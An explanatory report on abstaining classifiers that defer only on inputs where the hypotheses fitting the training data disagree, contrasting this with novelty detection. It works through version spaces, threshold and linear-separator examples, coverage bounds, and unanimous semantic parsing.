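# Unfamiliar inputs whose label every hypothesis that fits the training data agrees on

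## Two reasons to defer: an input is unusual, or its label is in doubt

Machine learning systems learn a rule from labelled examples and apply it to unlabelled inputs. Most return an answer for every input, but some can decline and pass the input to a person, which is known as deferral or abstention. In medical diagnosis, for instance, a classifier could take the easy cases and leave the hard ones to a doctor. The idea goes back to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) recount in *Classification with Reject Option* that the best policy for a system with the true probabilities of the labels is to abstain whenever the probability of the most likely label falls below a set threshold.

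Real systems don't have the true probabilities, so they need another way to decide when to defer. An input may be unlike anything in the training data, or the training data may leave its label in doubt. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, calls deferring in the first case novelty rejection and in the second ambiguity rejection. Its ambiguity category is broad, and includes doubt caused by classes that naturally overlap or by models too simple for the task. A narrower kind of doubt arises when several rules fit the examples equally well but give a new input different labels. Strangeness is an imperfect sign of this doubt. Examples usually carry most information about inputs like themselves, but the rules that fit them can still all agree on a very strange input or disagree on an ordinary-looking one.

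### Hypotheses that fit the data

A hypothesis is a rule that assigns a label, or an action, to every possible input. Mitchell's *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* (1997), a textbook chapter, uses the toy example of predicting from the weather whether a man named Aldo will enjoy his water sport that day. One hypothesis is "He enjoys it when the day is sunny and the wind is strong." The hypothesis class is the set of rules the learner considers. Mitchell's learner considers only rules that require certain values for some of six attributes (sky, air temperature, humidity, wind, water, forecast) and ignore the others. There are 973 distinct rules of this kind and 96 possible days.

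The learner then gets four labelled days, all with a strong wind. Aldo enjoyed the three that were sunny and warm, but not the one that was rainy and cold. Only six rules label all four days correctly: sunny; warm; sunny and warm; sunny with strong wind; warm with strong wind; and sunny and warm with strong wind. These six form the version space, the set of hypotheses in the class that fit all the training data.

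Suppose there are two new days, both with a light wind. The first is rainy and cold, and all six rules predict that Aldo will not enjoy it. It is a settled input, meaning that every hypothesis in the version space gives it the same label. The second is sunny and warm. Three rules don't depend on the wind and predict that he will enjoy it, while the other three require a strong wind and predict that he won't. It is a disputed input, meaning that at least two hypotheses in the version space label it differently. The agreement region is the set of all settled inputs. Mitchell points out that the learner can label a settled day as confidently as if it had already found the one correct rule, because all six rules give the same label. This requires realizability, the assumption that the correct rule is in the hypothesis class.

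A novelty detector flags an input for being unlike the training inputs, whatever its label might be. A crude one might flag any attribute value missing from the training data, and it would flag both of the light-wind days. Such a detector needs only the training inputs, as Hendrickx and colleagues note, so an engineer can put it in front of an existing model as a filter. The extreme version is Mitchell's rote learner, which stores its training examples and refuses to classify any day that is not among them.

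### The tank classifier

A well-known story about a neural network shows the difference more clearly. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues tell it in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the story, the US Army trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did so well that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American tanks under cloud, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

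This story works as a parable, but it almost certainly never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects decades of contradictory versions and traces their probable origin to a speculative question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Taylor and colleagues cite a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, but the passage, quoted in Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* (2015), is about woods with and without tanks, and the Dreyfuses call the story a legend.

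Suppose every tank in the training photos was green and stood in the same grassy field, and the hypothesis class contains only two rules. One labels photos by tank type, using the shape of the hull and turret. The other labels bright photos Soviet and dim ones US. Both rules fit every training photo. Two systems are then given the same four new photos. One defers when a novelty detector flags the input, and the other defers when the hypotheses disagree.

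| New photograph | Next to the training photos | Label by tank type | Label by brightness | Deferring on novelty | Deferring on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Soviet tank, usual field, sun | Familiar | Soviet | Soviet | Answers | Answers "Soviet" |
| US tank, usual field, sun | Looks familiar | US | Soviet | Answers, perhaps wrongly | Defers |
| Soviet tank in white paint, bright snowfield | Novel | Soviet | Soviet | Defers | Answers "Soviet" |
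| US tank in white paint, bright snowfield | Novel | US | Soviet | Defers | Defers |

The novelty detector doesn't flag the US tank in the sunny field because the training photos include many US tanks, many sunny scenes and that field, though never a US tank in sunshine. The system then labels the photo using whichever rule it happened to learn in training. In the story, that rule was based on brightness, so the system labels the US tank Soviet. A detector that compared combinations of features might flag the photo.

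The novelty detector makes the opposite error with the white Soviet tank. The paint and the snow make the photograph stranger than anything in training, but neither hypothesis depends on paint, and the snow only makes the picture brighter, so both hypotheses give the label Soviet. The detector still blocks the photograph, and a person has to look at it even though the training data already determines its label. The rest of this report is about inputs like this one, which are unfamiliar but get the same label from every hypothesis that fits the training data.

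If the four photographs turned up equally often, both systems would have a coverage (the share of inputs that a system answers itself) of one half. But the system that defers on disagreement gets both of its answers right whichever of the two hypotheses is true, while the other system has to guess on one of the two photographs it answers.

The two kinds of deferral also give the system different information. Once a person labels the sunny US tank American, the brightness rule no longer fits the data. Only the tank-type rule remains, so the label of the white US tank on the snowfield is no longer in doubt either. A system that defers on novelty defers on the white Soviet tank but never on the sunny US tank, and the label it receives rules out neither rule.

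Whether an input's label is in doubt depends on the hypothesis class. A third rule, "Soviet if the tank is green and the light is bright, otherwise US", fits every training photo as well as the other two do, but it labels the white Soviet tank as American, so adding it puts that photo's label in doubt. A designer can't avoid this dependence by allowing every conceivable rule. Mitchell shows that the rules that fit the training data would then split evenly on every input outside the training set, so no new label would ever be settled.

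*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that treat an image classifier's doubt about a label as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. The models tested were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They were unsure how to label some ordinary ImageNet pictures that contain several objects, and their doubt barely separated these pictures from images of classes absent from their training data (a score of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the methods also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average, because the models were confident about them. One model's confidence is weaker than agreement among all the hypotheses that fit the training data, and many of these confident labels were wrong because the right class was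 not on the list. Still, the experiments show that doubt about a label can't substitute for a measure of how unusual the input is, or vice versa.

Li and colleagues also separate shifts that bring in a new class from shifts that leave the label unchanged, such as going from handwritten to typed characters or from photographs to cartoons. White paint is the second kind of shift, since it changes neither tank's nationality. But that alone doesn't settle what the labels are, and the American tank's label is still in dispute.

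Some methods can report both reasons for deferring. Conformal prediction tries each possible label, measures how odd the input would look among past examples if it had that label, and keeps the labels that don't make it look too odd. When there are two possible labels, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret keeping both as a sign of ambiguity and keeping neither as a sign of novelty. The result for the white Soviet tank would depend on how oddness is measured. If paint counts for a lot, the method may keep neither label. If only the hull and turret count, it keeps just "Soviet" and the system answers.

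### Ambiguity identification and conservative concepts

In alignment research, deferring on disagreement is part of a problem called inductive ambiguity identification, which Taylor and colleagues take from Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The aim is a system that asks the user about a new case only when it notices that its training data leaves the case open. Taylor and colleagues argue that what people want is too complex and context-dependent to write down, so a system will have to learn it from examples of outcomes that people did and didn't like, and to recognize situations that those examples don't adequately cover. In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk that MIRI published, Taylor gives the example of a training set of house cats and dogs, which leaves open whether a wild cat counts as a cat.

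A learner can ask many questions and still miss the ambiguity. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes a hypothetical tank detector that classifies images by brightness. To locate its cutoff precisely, it shows the user random pixel patterns of intermediate brightness. The baffled user labels them all "not tanks". The detector then has a more exact brightness threshold but still has not identified the possibility that the user might have meant tanks.

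The basic procedure for deferring on disagreement comes from the KWIK framework in *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008). In its simplest form, the learner keeps the whole version space. If all the remaining hypotheses give an input the same label, the learner outputs that label. Otherwise it outputs ⊥, for "I don't know", receives the true label, and deletes every hypothesis that got it wrong. Each deferral removes at least one hypothesis, so with a finite class of |H| hypotheses and noise-free labels, the learner defers at most |H| − 1 times.

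"Knows What It Knows" gives the example of a bar where one regular starts fights and another, if present, prevents them. The owner wants to predict from the group in the bar whether a fight will break out. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so a learner that defers only when the remaining pairs disagree will defer at most 89 times. A learner that defers on every group it has not seen before could defer 1,024 times, once for each possible group.

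The KWIK guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the new inputs and they don't resemble the old ones. A single inaccurate answer counts as failure of the whole run. This standard suits the settings Taylor and colleagues have in mind, where one mistake could be catastrophic. They acknowledged that in 2016, efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets of hypotheses or linear rules in a few dimensions.

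Conservative concepts address a different worry. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, a page by Yudkowsky, gives the example of someone with a category in mind who accepts 3, 5, 13 and 19 but rejects 4, 14 and 28. The rules "all odd numbers", "all odd numbers between 3 and 19" and "all primes between 3 and 19" all fit, and each is narrower than the one before. A conservative learner prefers a rule that admits few instances but is still reasonably simple. Without the preference for simplicity, it could choose "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", which excludes every new case.

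The worry is about systems that choose their own instances, such as one told to make a screwdriver, rather than systems given their inputs, such as a classifier of tank photographs. In the example from Taylor and colleagues, the system has learned from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and the easiest thing to make that fits its concept may be a uselessly tiny screwdriver. In Arbital's example, five burritos and five other objects give a learner no reason to add "and not poisonous" to its rule, and an example containing one poison may not teach it to avoid others. Yudkowsky hopes that a narrow boundary around good burritos would spare people from having to think of every such gap in advance, though it would also leave out some good burritos. In the MIRI talk, Taylor accepts the same tradeoff for sandwiches, because rejecting a perfectly good one is a less risky mistake than approving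 a toxic one.

A narrow boundary behaves much like a novelty detector on unfamiliar inputs, though it also uses negative examples and withholds only the positive label. Yudkowsky proposes a version with deferral, in which the system flags the unusual steps of a plan and the user checks them.

Taylor and colleagues suggest joining the two lines of work by defining the conservative concept as the set of instances that are unambiguously positive. If "Soviet" is the positive label, this concept includes the white Soviet tank, because both hypotheses agree on it, whereas a narrow boundary around green tanks in sunny fields excludes it. Which approach is better depends on the hypothesis class. If the class contains both "a burrito" and "a burrito free of botulinum toxin", the hypotheses disagree about a poisoned burrito, so the disagreement rule flags it. If the class has no hypothesis about poison,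 every hypothesis may accept the poisoned burrito, and only a narrower boundary could exclude it, provided the poison affects something the system measures.

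## How training data can fix a label far from every training example

The training photos determined the label of the white Soviet tank, although none of them looked like it. The same thing happens with numerical inputs, whose distance from the training data is easy to measure.

Write H for the hypothesis class and S for the training data, which consists of inputs x₁, …, xₘ and their labels y₁, …, yₘ. The version space V and the agreement region A are then

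V = {h in H : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i}

A = {x : h(x) = g(x) for all h and g in V}

An input x is settled if it lies in A and disputed if it doesn't. These definitions don't depend on the distance between x and the training inputs.

### What a settled answer guarantees

Assume realizability, so that the true rule f is in H, and assume that the training labels contain no errors. Every answer on a settled input is then correct:

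1. The true rule f is in H and fits S, so f is in V.
2. If x is settled, every hypothesis in V gives it the same label, and f is one of them.
3. That label is therefore f(x), the correct one.

On a disputed input, no method can guarantee a correct answer:

1. If x is disputed, V contains two hypotheses, h₁ and h₂, that label it differently.
2. Both fit S, so the learner would have received the same training data whichever of them was true.
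3. Whatever label the learner gives x, it is wrong in one of the two cases.

The agreement region is therefore the largest set of inputs on which a learner can be certain of its answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, prove a version of this that accounts for the distribution of inputs. They study "perfect" learners, which make no errors on the inputs they answer, whatever the true rule and distribution. If a learner answers a disputed input x, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution in which x has a small probability ε and the m training inputs share the rest equally. This distribution has some chance of producing exactly the training data S. If the true rule is a hypothesis that fits S but contradicts the learner's answer on x, the learner then errs with probability ε, so it isn't perfect. A perfect learner therefore can't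 answer any disputed input, and the one with the highest coverage answers every settled input.

### Thresholds on a line

Suppose each hypothesis is a threshold t, which labels a number yes if it is at least t and no otherwise. The training data has two examples, 10 labeled no and 20 labeled yes. The first rules out every threshold of 10 or less, and the second rules out every threshold above 20. The version space is the infinite set of thresholds greater than 10 and at most 20.

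The number 1,000 is larger than all of these thresholds, so it is a settled yes, although the nearest training example is 980 away. The number 15 is only 5 away from both examples, but it is disputed, because a threshold of 12 makes it a yes and a threshold of 18 makes it a no. Even 10.1, which is only 0.1 away from the nearest example, is disputed.

One example, 20 labeled yes, is enough to determine the label of 1,000, because every threshold that labels 20 yes also labels every larger number yes. If the class also included rules with an upper limit, some rules that fit the example would label 1,000 yes and others would label it no.

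The label of a disputed input may still be easy to guess. If all thresholds between 10 and 20 were equally likely, "yes" would have a 90% chance of being right for 19. The optimality proof rules out a guarantee for 19, but a system that can tolerate some errors might reasonably answer "yes" anyway.

### Lines through the origin

Now let the inputs be points in the plane. Each hypothesis is a linear separator, a straight line through the origin with positive points on one side and negative points on the other. It has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and labels the point (x₁, x₂) positive if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than zero and negative otherwise.

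The training data contains two positive points, (1, 2) and (2, 1), so every hypothesis in the version space satisfies

w₁ + 2w₂ > 0 and 2w₁ + w₂ > 0.

Adding the two inequalities gives 3w₁ + 3w₂ > 0, and multiplying by 100/3 gives 100w₁ + 100w₂ > 0. Every remaining hypothesis therefore labels (100, 100) positive. This point is a positive combination of the training points, 100/3 times the first plus 100/3 times the second, and it is about 139 units from the nearest one.

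The point (3, −1) is only about 2.2 units from (2, 1), but two separators that fit the data give it different labels. The separator with weights (1, 0) uses only the first coordinate, and the one with weights (0, 1) uses only the second. Both label the two training points positive. On (3, −1), the first outputs 3, so its label is positive, while the second outputs −1, so its label is negative.

All positive combinations of the two examples are settled as positive. They form a wedge about 37 degrees wide that starts at the origin and goes on forever. The opposite wedge is settled as negative, because weights that give a point a sum above zero give its reflection through the origin a sum below zero. So (−100, −100) is settled as negative, even though the training data contains no negative examples.

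Distance from the data and doubt about the label are therefore different quantities. A novelty detector with a distance cut-off can't reproduce the agreement region here, because any cut-off high enough to accept (100, 100) also accepts (3, −1), where the hypotheses disagree. Measuring angles instead of distances would work better, because doubling both coordinates of a point never changes its label under these hypotheses. But an engineer would have to know the hypothesis class to choose that measure, and the detector would still flag (−100, −100), because it lies in the opposite direction from the examples, even though the hypotheses agree on its label.

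The two wedges cover only about a fifth of all directions. A label for (3, −1) would raise the share of directions with settled labels to about 45% if positive and to 75% if negative. A label for (100, 100) would settle nothing new. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012), in *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification*, connect this to active learning, in which a learner chooses the inputs that a person should label. A perfect learner can choose them by requesting a label whenever it would otherwise abstain.

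More labels shrink the disputed region but never remove it. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues prove in *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) that points close enough to the true boundary are always disputed, provided that no training example lies exactly on the boundary, because the line can tilt slightly without crossing any example. An input in the middle of the training data can therefore be disputed even when one far outside it is settled.

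### Coverage on inputs like the training data

In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) study programs that output "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". They call a program reliable if its "Yes" and "No" are never wrong. A program that always outputs "I don't know" is reliable, but a guarantee that applies to almost nothing is of little use. So they also want the program to be useful, which means that it rarely outputs "I don't know" on inputs from the same distribution as its training examples.

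One example is a simplified version of the US tax rule for who counts as a dependent. The full rule may be too complicated to learn all at once, so a teacher splits it into pieces, such as "my child or my parent", and teaches one per lesson. For each piece, the learner keeps the version space, which is every formula that fits the training examples. If all these formulas agree on whether the piece applies to a person, the learner can use that answer in the next lesson. If they disagree, it discards that person as an example. This stops mistakes in one lesson from spreading to later ones. For an unusual case, such as an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died, the finished program can output "I don't know" instead of a wrong answer.

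For a finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener calculate how much coverage to expect. With m training examples, and test inputs from the same distribution, the coverage of the best perfect learner is at least

1 − (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. In the bar example, the hypotheses were 90 pairs of regulars. After 1,000 evenings, the owner could be 95% confident of a coverage of at least 93%. After 100 evenings the bound is only 35%, although the real coverage might be much higher.

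A learner that answers only when certain may defer more often than a learner that always answers would err. A learner that answers every time, using any one pair that fits the 1,000 evenings, would err on less than 1% of future evenings, at the same level of confidence. The bound on its errors grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, whereas the bound on deferrals grows with the number itself. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that, in the worst case, no bound on deferrals could be better by more than a constant factor.

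Infinite classes can do far worse. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a case where the hypotheses are all the straight lines in the plane, and the points lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with positive points on one and negative points on the other. Each new point on an arc sticks out slightly beyond the straight edge between its neighbours, so there is always a line that fits the training data but cuts the new point off from the rest of its arc. Coverage is therefore zero after any finite number of examples, even though the new points come from the same arcs as the training points. For the same class, coverage approaches 100% as the training data grows if the points come from a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters.

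With thresholds, disputes become rare as the training data grows, whatever distribution the numbers come from. A new number is disputed only if it is closer to the true threshold than every training example on its side. Among n training numbers and one new number from the same distribution, at most two can be the closest on their side, so the chance that the new number is disputed is at most 2/(n + 1). If the learner receives the true label after each answer or deferral, it can be expected to defer on fewer than 30 of the first million numbers.

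Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) show in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* that this kind of bound still holds when an adversary inserts extra, correctly labeled numbers into the stream. The learner makes no errors on any number, and the count of deferrals on the genuine ones still grows only logarithmically. If the learner could not defer, the adversary could force an error on every inserted number by choosing numbers closer and closer to the threshold.

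Goel and colleagues explain which classes behave this well in terms of the star number. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which, starting from some hypothesis, switching to another hypothesis in the class can change the label of any one input and leave the rest the same. For thresholds it is 2, because only the nearest input on either side of the threshold can change alone. For intervals, which label a number yes if it lies between two limits, it is infinite, because if an interval contains none of the inputs, switching to a very short interval can change the label of any one of them alone. A learner that has seen only no's therefore can't determine the label of any new number, since the interval might contain that number and none of those already seen. The share of inputs that the learner defers on goes to zero over time for every distribution if the star number is finite,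 but stays high for some distributions if it is infinite.

In such cases, Goel and colleagues think deferring on every disputed input is too cautious. If the inputs labeled yes form several intervals, they suggest that the learner answer whenever the nearest examples on both sides have the same label. The learner will make some mistakes, but each one reveals an interval or a gap it had missed, so the number of mistakes is limited.

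### When training and test inputs have no region in common

The correctness proof doesn't depend on where the test inputs come from. Balcan and colleagues consider training inputs from a distribution P and test inputs from a different distribution Q, both labelled by the same true rule in H. A settled answer is correct even if P and Q don't overlap. For example, the hypotheses might be linear separators, with all the training points in one ball and all the test points in another.

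Most theory about such shifts concerns the average error on the test inputs, and many of its bounds include a distance between P and Q. For two separate balls, several standard distances take their maximum value of 1, and the bounds then allow any error rate. The guarantee for settled inputs still holds because it applies to each input individually.

The coverage does depend on Q. To bound it, Balcan and colleagues adapt the disagreement coefficient, which Hanneke introduced for a single distribution. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses the coefficient to bound how often a learner abstains. The definition starts with all the hypotheses that differ from the true rule on at most a share r of inputs. Each of them is nearly right, but they may be wrong in different places, so the share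 of inputs on which at least two of them disagree can be much larger than r. The coefficient is the largest ratio of this share to r, over all r above some small ε. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv also treat noisy data, for which the guarantee is weaker. With high probability, the learner's answers match those of the best hypothesis in the class, but that hypothesis may itself be wrong.

Balcan and colleagues use P to measure how close a hypothesis is to the true rule, and Q to measure how often the close hypotheses disagree. Let B(r) be the set of hypotheses that differ from f on at most a share r of training inputs, as measured by P, and let DIS(B(r)) be the set of inputs on which at least two of them disagree. Their coefficient is

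Θ(ε) = the largest value, over all r ≥ ε, of Q(DIS(B(r))) / r

where Q(…) is the share of test inputs that fall in the set. With enough training examples, the expected coverage on test inputs is at least

1 − Θ(ε) · ε − δ.

"Enough" means at least (c/ε²)(d + ln(1/δ)) examples. Here c is a fixed constant and d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. For thresholds, d is 1.

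With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every hypothesis that fits the training data differs from f on at most a share ε of training inputs. The version space then lies inside B(ε), so every disputed input lies in DIS(B(ε)). By the definition of Θ, at most a share Θ(ε) · ε of test inputs fall in that set. The final δ accounts for the chance that the first step of this proof fails because of an unlucky training sample.

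Thresholds show how the coefficient behaves. Let the true threshold be 0 and let the training numbers be spread evenly between −½ and ½. For small r, B(r) then consists of the thresholds between −r and r, which disagree only on numbers in that range. The table compares three sets of test numbers, each spread evenly over its range. Balcan and colleagues work out the first two coefficients, and the same calculation gives the third. The last column follows from the chance that none of 100 training examples falls between a test number and the threshold.

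| Test numbers | Share outside the training range | Coefficient (small r) | Share deferred after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −½ to ½, as in training | None | 2 | About 2% |
| From −1 to 1 | Half | 1 | About 1% |
| From −0.01 to 0.01 | None | 100 | About 63% |

In the second row, half of the test numbers lie outside the training range, yet coverage goes up. Once the training data has an example on each side of 0, every hypothesis that fits the data agrees on the labels of these outside numbers. In the third row, every test number is well inside the training range, but the learner defers on most of them because they are close to the threshold. A detector that flagged numbers outside the training range would block half of the test numbers in the second row and none in the third.

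Balcan and colleagues find similar results for linear separators through the origin. If the training points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the test points over a sphere of radius 2, no test point matches a training point, but the coefficient is the same as if both came from the smaller sphere. Moving a point directly away from the origin doesn't change its label, so the training data determines the labels of test points as often as those of new points from the smaller sphere. The coefficient also stays moderate for many shifts between bell-shaped distributions with the same centre and spread. In d dimensions, it grows roughly in proportion to √d · log(d/ε), so the bound approaches full coverage as the training data grows and ε shrinks.

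If the centre of the test points moves, the bound falls by twice the distance moved, measured in standard deviations, so it guarantees nothing after a move of half a standard deviation. This is pessimistic for some directions, since the training data would eventually fix the labels of nearly all the test points if they moved straight away from the boundary.

Coverage is generally high when the training data leaves only hypotheses close to the true rule and few test inputs fall where those hypotheses disagree. It is low when training inputs are scarce in the places that would decide between the hypotheses and many test inputs fall where they disagree. Balcan and colleagues also show this for curved boundaries, where their bound on the coefficient rises when the training distribution is thin near places where the test distribution is dense.

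A few training examples may be enough to prove a settled input's label. *Proofs as Explanations* (2025) studies such sets of examples, which it calls certificates. The example 20 is a certificate for 1,000, and the points (1, 2) and (2, 1) are a certificate for (100, 100). Having extra certificates also protects against errors in the training data. Suppose up to b training labels are wrong, and the data contains 2b + 1 non-overlapping sets of examples that would each be a certificate for an input if labelled correctly. The errors can affect at most b of these sets, so the other b + 1, a majority, still give the right label.

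An input that the training distribution never produces can have a certificate only if a large enough random sample has some chance of settling its label. The point (3, −1) may not meet this condition. If every training point lies in the wedge between (1, 2) and (2, 1), the separators with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit the training data but disagree on (3, −1), no matter how many examples it contains. Settling the label requires an example from outside the wedge.

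## New combinations of familiar parts: a worked example from language

If someone asks a question-answering system how many painkillers to take, "don't know" is a better reply than a wrong number. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) start from this example in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*. They build a system that answers settled inputs and defers on all others, a rule they call the unanimity principle. The correctness proof in the previous section covers this rule. Khani and colleagues add a hypothesis class for language. With this class, checking agreement takes little computation, and many new sentences are settled.

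Their task is semantic parsing, which means translating a question such as "area of Ohio" into a query that a database can run.

### Sentences as counts of words

The system represents a sentence by how many times each word occurs, ignoring word order. It represents a meaning by how many times each predicate occurs. Predicates are the symbols that make up a query, and are written in capitals below. A hypothesis gives each word a fixed bundle of predicates, which may be empty, and the meaning of a sentence is the sum of its words' bundles. The training data pairs whole sentences with whole meanings, so it doesn't show which word contributes which predicate.

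Suppose there are three training sentences:

| Sentence | area | of | cities | in | Ohio | Iowa | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| area of Iowa | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | AREA, IOWA |
| cities in Ohio | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | CITY, OHIO |
| cities in Iowa | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | CITY, IOWA |

The word counts form a matrix S with one row per sentence. The predicate counts form a matrix T, also with one row per sentence. A hypothesis is a matrix M with one row per word and one column per predicate, and it fits the training data if

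SM = T.

The entries of M are non-negative integers, and only four such matrices fit the three sentences. "Ohio" must contribute OHIO, because "cities" and "in" also occur in "cities in Iowa", whose meaning doesn't include OHIO. By the same reasoning, "Iowa" must contribute IOWA. But AREA could come from "area" or "of", and CITY could come from "cities" or "in", because the words in each pair always occur together.

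Now take two new sentences, "area of Ohio" and "area in Ohio". The four mappings translate them as follows:

| Word that contributes AREA | Word that contributes CITY | "area of Ohio" | "area in Ohio" |
|---|---|---|---|
| area | cities | AREA, OHIO | AREA, OHIO |
| of | cities | AREA, OHIO | OHIO |
| area | in | AREA, OHIO | AREA, CITY, OHIO |
| of | in | AREA, OHIO | CITY, OHIO |

The first sentence is settled, but the second is disputed because each mapping gives it a different answer. Yet each sentence consists of familiar words, shares two words with its nearest training sentence, and contains one familiar pair of neighbouring words and one unfamiliar pair. A novelty detector based on any of these features would treat the two sentences alike.

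### Adding and subtracting sentences

"Area of Ohio" is settled because it is a sum and difference of training sentences:

"area of Ohio" = "cities in Ohio" − "cities in Iowa" + "area of Iowa"

The subtraction cancels "cities" and "in", and the addition cancels "Iowa". Since the meaning of a sentence is a sum over its words, the same arithmetic applies to the meanings:

(CITY + OHIO) − (CITY + IOWA) + (AREA + IOWA) = AREA + OHIO

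This works for every mapping that fits the data, so the learner never has to find out which word contributes AREA.

Khani and colleagues prove that, if the entries of M can be any numbers, including fractions and negative numbers, such sums are the only settled sentences. Write x for the row of word counts of a new sentence. It is settled exactly when it lies in the row space of S, which means that x = αS for some list α of multipliers, one for each training sentence. The proof has two directions:

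1. If x = αS, then xM = αSM = αT for every M that fits. The result doesn't depend on M, so all the mappings agree.
2. If x is not in the row space, there is a list of word weights that adds up to zero on every training sentence but not on x. Adding these weights to a column of M changes the meaning of x and leaves all the training meanings as they were, so two mappings that fit disagree on x.

For "area in Ohio", one such list gives "area" a weight of −1, "of" a weight of +1 and every other word a weight of zero. Each training sentence contains both "area" and "of" or neither, so its total is zero. "Area in Ohio" contains only "area", so its total is −1. Adding these weights to the AREA column moves AREA from "area" to "of", which is the difference between the first two mappings in the table.

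With the lines through the origin in the previous section, a label gave only the sign of a sum, so the learner could use only positive combinations of the positive examples. Here a label gives the sum itself, so the learner can subtract examples as well as add them.

### Relaxed constraints and the two-mapping test

Checking whether all the whole-number mappings that fit the training data agree on a new sentence is slow in the worst case. Khani and colleagues' method gives each predicate a random weight, then finds the largest and smallest weighted totals these mappings could give the sentence. If the two totals are equal, the mappings agree on the sentence with probability 1. Finding each total means solving an integer linear program, a type of problem with no known fast general method, and the system has to solve two for every new sentence.

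It is faster to relax the constraints, first by allowing fractions and then negative numbers too. Each step adds mappings to the version space and removes none, so the true mapping stays in and any answer that all the mappings share is still correct. But the added mappings may disagree with the others, so the settled set can only shrink or stay the same.

Allowing negative numbers can make the system defer unnecessarily, for example on the one-word sentence "Ohio". Without negative numbers, "Ohio" can only mean OHIO. With them, another mapping fits the three training sentences: "Ohio" means OHIO + CITY, "Iowa" means IOWA + CITY, "area" means AREA − CITY, and the other words mean nothing. The mappings that fit therefore no longer agree on "Ohio". They still agree on "area of Ohio", because the extra CITY from "Ohio" cancels the − CITY from "area".

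If M can contain fractions but not negative numbers, the system can check agreement by comparing just two mappings. In the example, let p be the share of AREA that comes from "area", with the rest from "of", and let q be the share of CITY that comes from "cities", with the rest from "in". Every mapping that fits is a point (p, q) in a square, and the four whole-number mappings are its corners. Every mapping in the square gives "area of Ohio" p + (1 − p) = 1 copy of AREA, but gives "Ohio area" only p copies. Two mappings therefore agree on "Ohio area" only if they have the same p, and the probability of that is zero if they are chosen at random from the square.

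The two mappings have to be suitably random, because some pairs agree on a disputed sentence by accident. For example, the corners in the first and third rows of the table agree on the disputed sentence "Ohio area" because both take AREA from "area". Khani and colleagues avoid such accidents by choosing one mapping in the interior of the version space and drawing the other at random from a small ball around it. For any disputed sentence, the mappings that agree with the first one form a thin slice of the ball, like a line through a disc, and a random draw lands on it with probability zero. So if the two mappings agree on a sentence, it is settled with probability 1. Finding the two mappings takes one linear program during training. After that, the system only has to translate each new sentence twice and compare the results.

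### Errors and ambiguity in the labels

The guarantee can survive wrong labels if the learner knows a limit on how many there are. Suppose an adversary has added or deleted at most n predicates across all the training meanings. The learner then keeps every whole-number mapping that satisfies

‖SM − T‖₁ ≤ n,

where the left side counts the predicates that would have to be added or deleted to make the mapping's translations match the labels. The true mapping satisfies this, so unanimous answers are still correct, but there are more mappings and fewer settled sentences. In the example, allowing one mistake puts "area of Ohio" in doubt, because OHIO occurs in only one training label and that occurrence might be the mistake. Three separately labelled copies of each training sentence would settle it again, since one mistake can spoil only one copy.

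The version with fractions can't use this rule directly. If a mapping's total error is below the allowed limit, each of its entries can change slightly and the mapping will still fit, so no sentence is settled. Khani and colleagues suggest first using the whole-number version to remove any training example that the others don't settle, then applying the faster methods to the rest.

They treat ambiguous labels in a similar way. Answers to questions are easier to collect than database queries are to write, but several queries may fit the same answer. For example, 44825 is both the area of Ohio in square miles and the zip code of the town of Chatfield. The learner therefore considers every combination of a mapping and a choice of queries that fits the data, and it answers a new question only if all of these combinations give that question the same meaning.

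### Experiments on artificial data and GeoQuery

Khani and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 50 words and 20 predicates, where each word contributed up to two predicates. They used 120 training sentences and 50 test sentences. Precision, the share of the system's answers that were correct, was 100% for the whole-number version and both relaxations. Recall, the share of all test sentences answered correctly, rose more slowly for the relaxations, but all three versions reached 100% with enough training data. When they corrupted some labels, precision stayed at 100% and recall fell.

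They also compared unanimity with a more ordinary method that fits a single mapping by least squares and defers when its predicate counts aren't close enough to whole numbers. On the training subset least favourable to this method, its precision was below 100% at every cut-off. A badly chosen subset could reduce the unanimous system's recall but not its precision.

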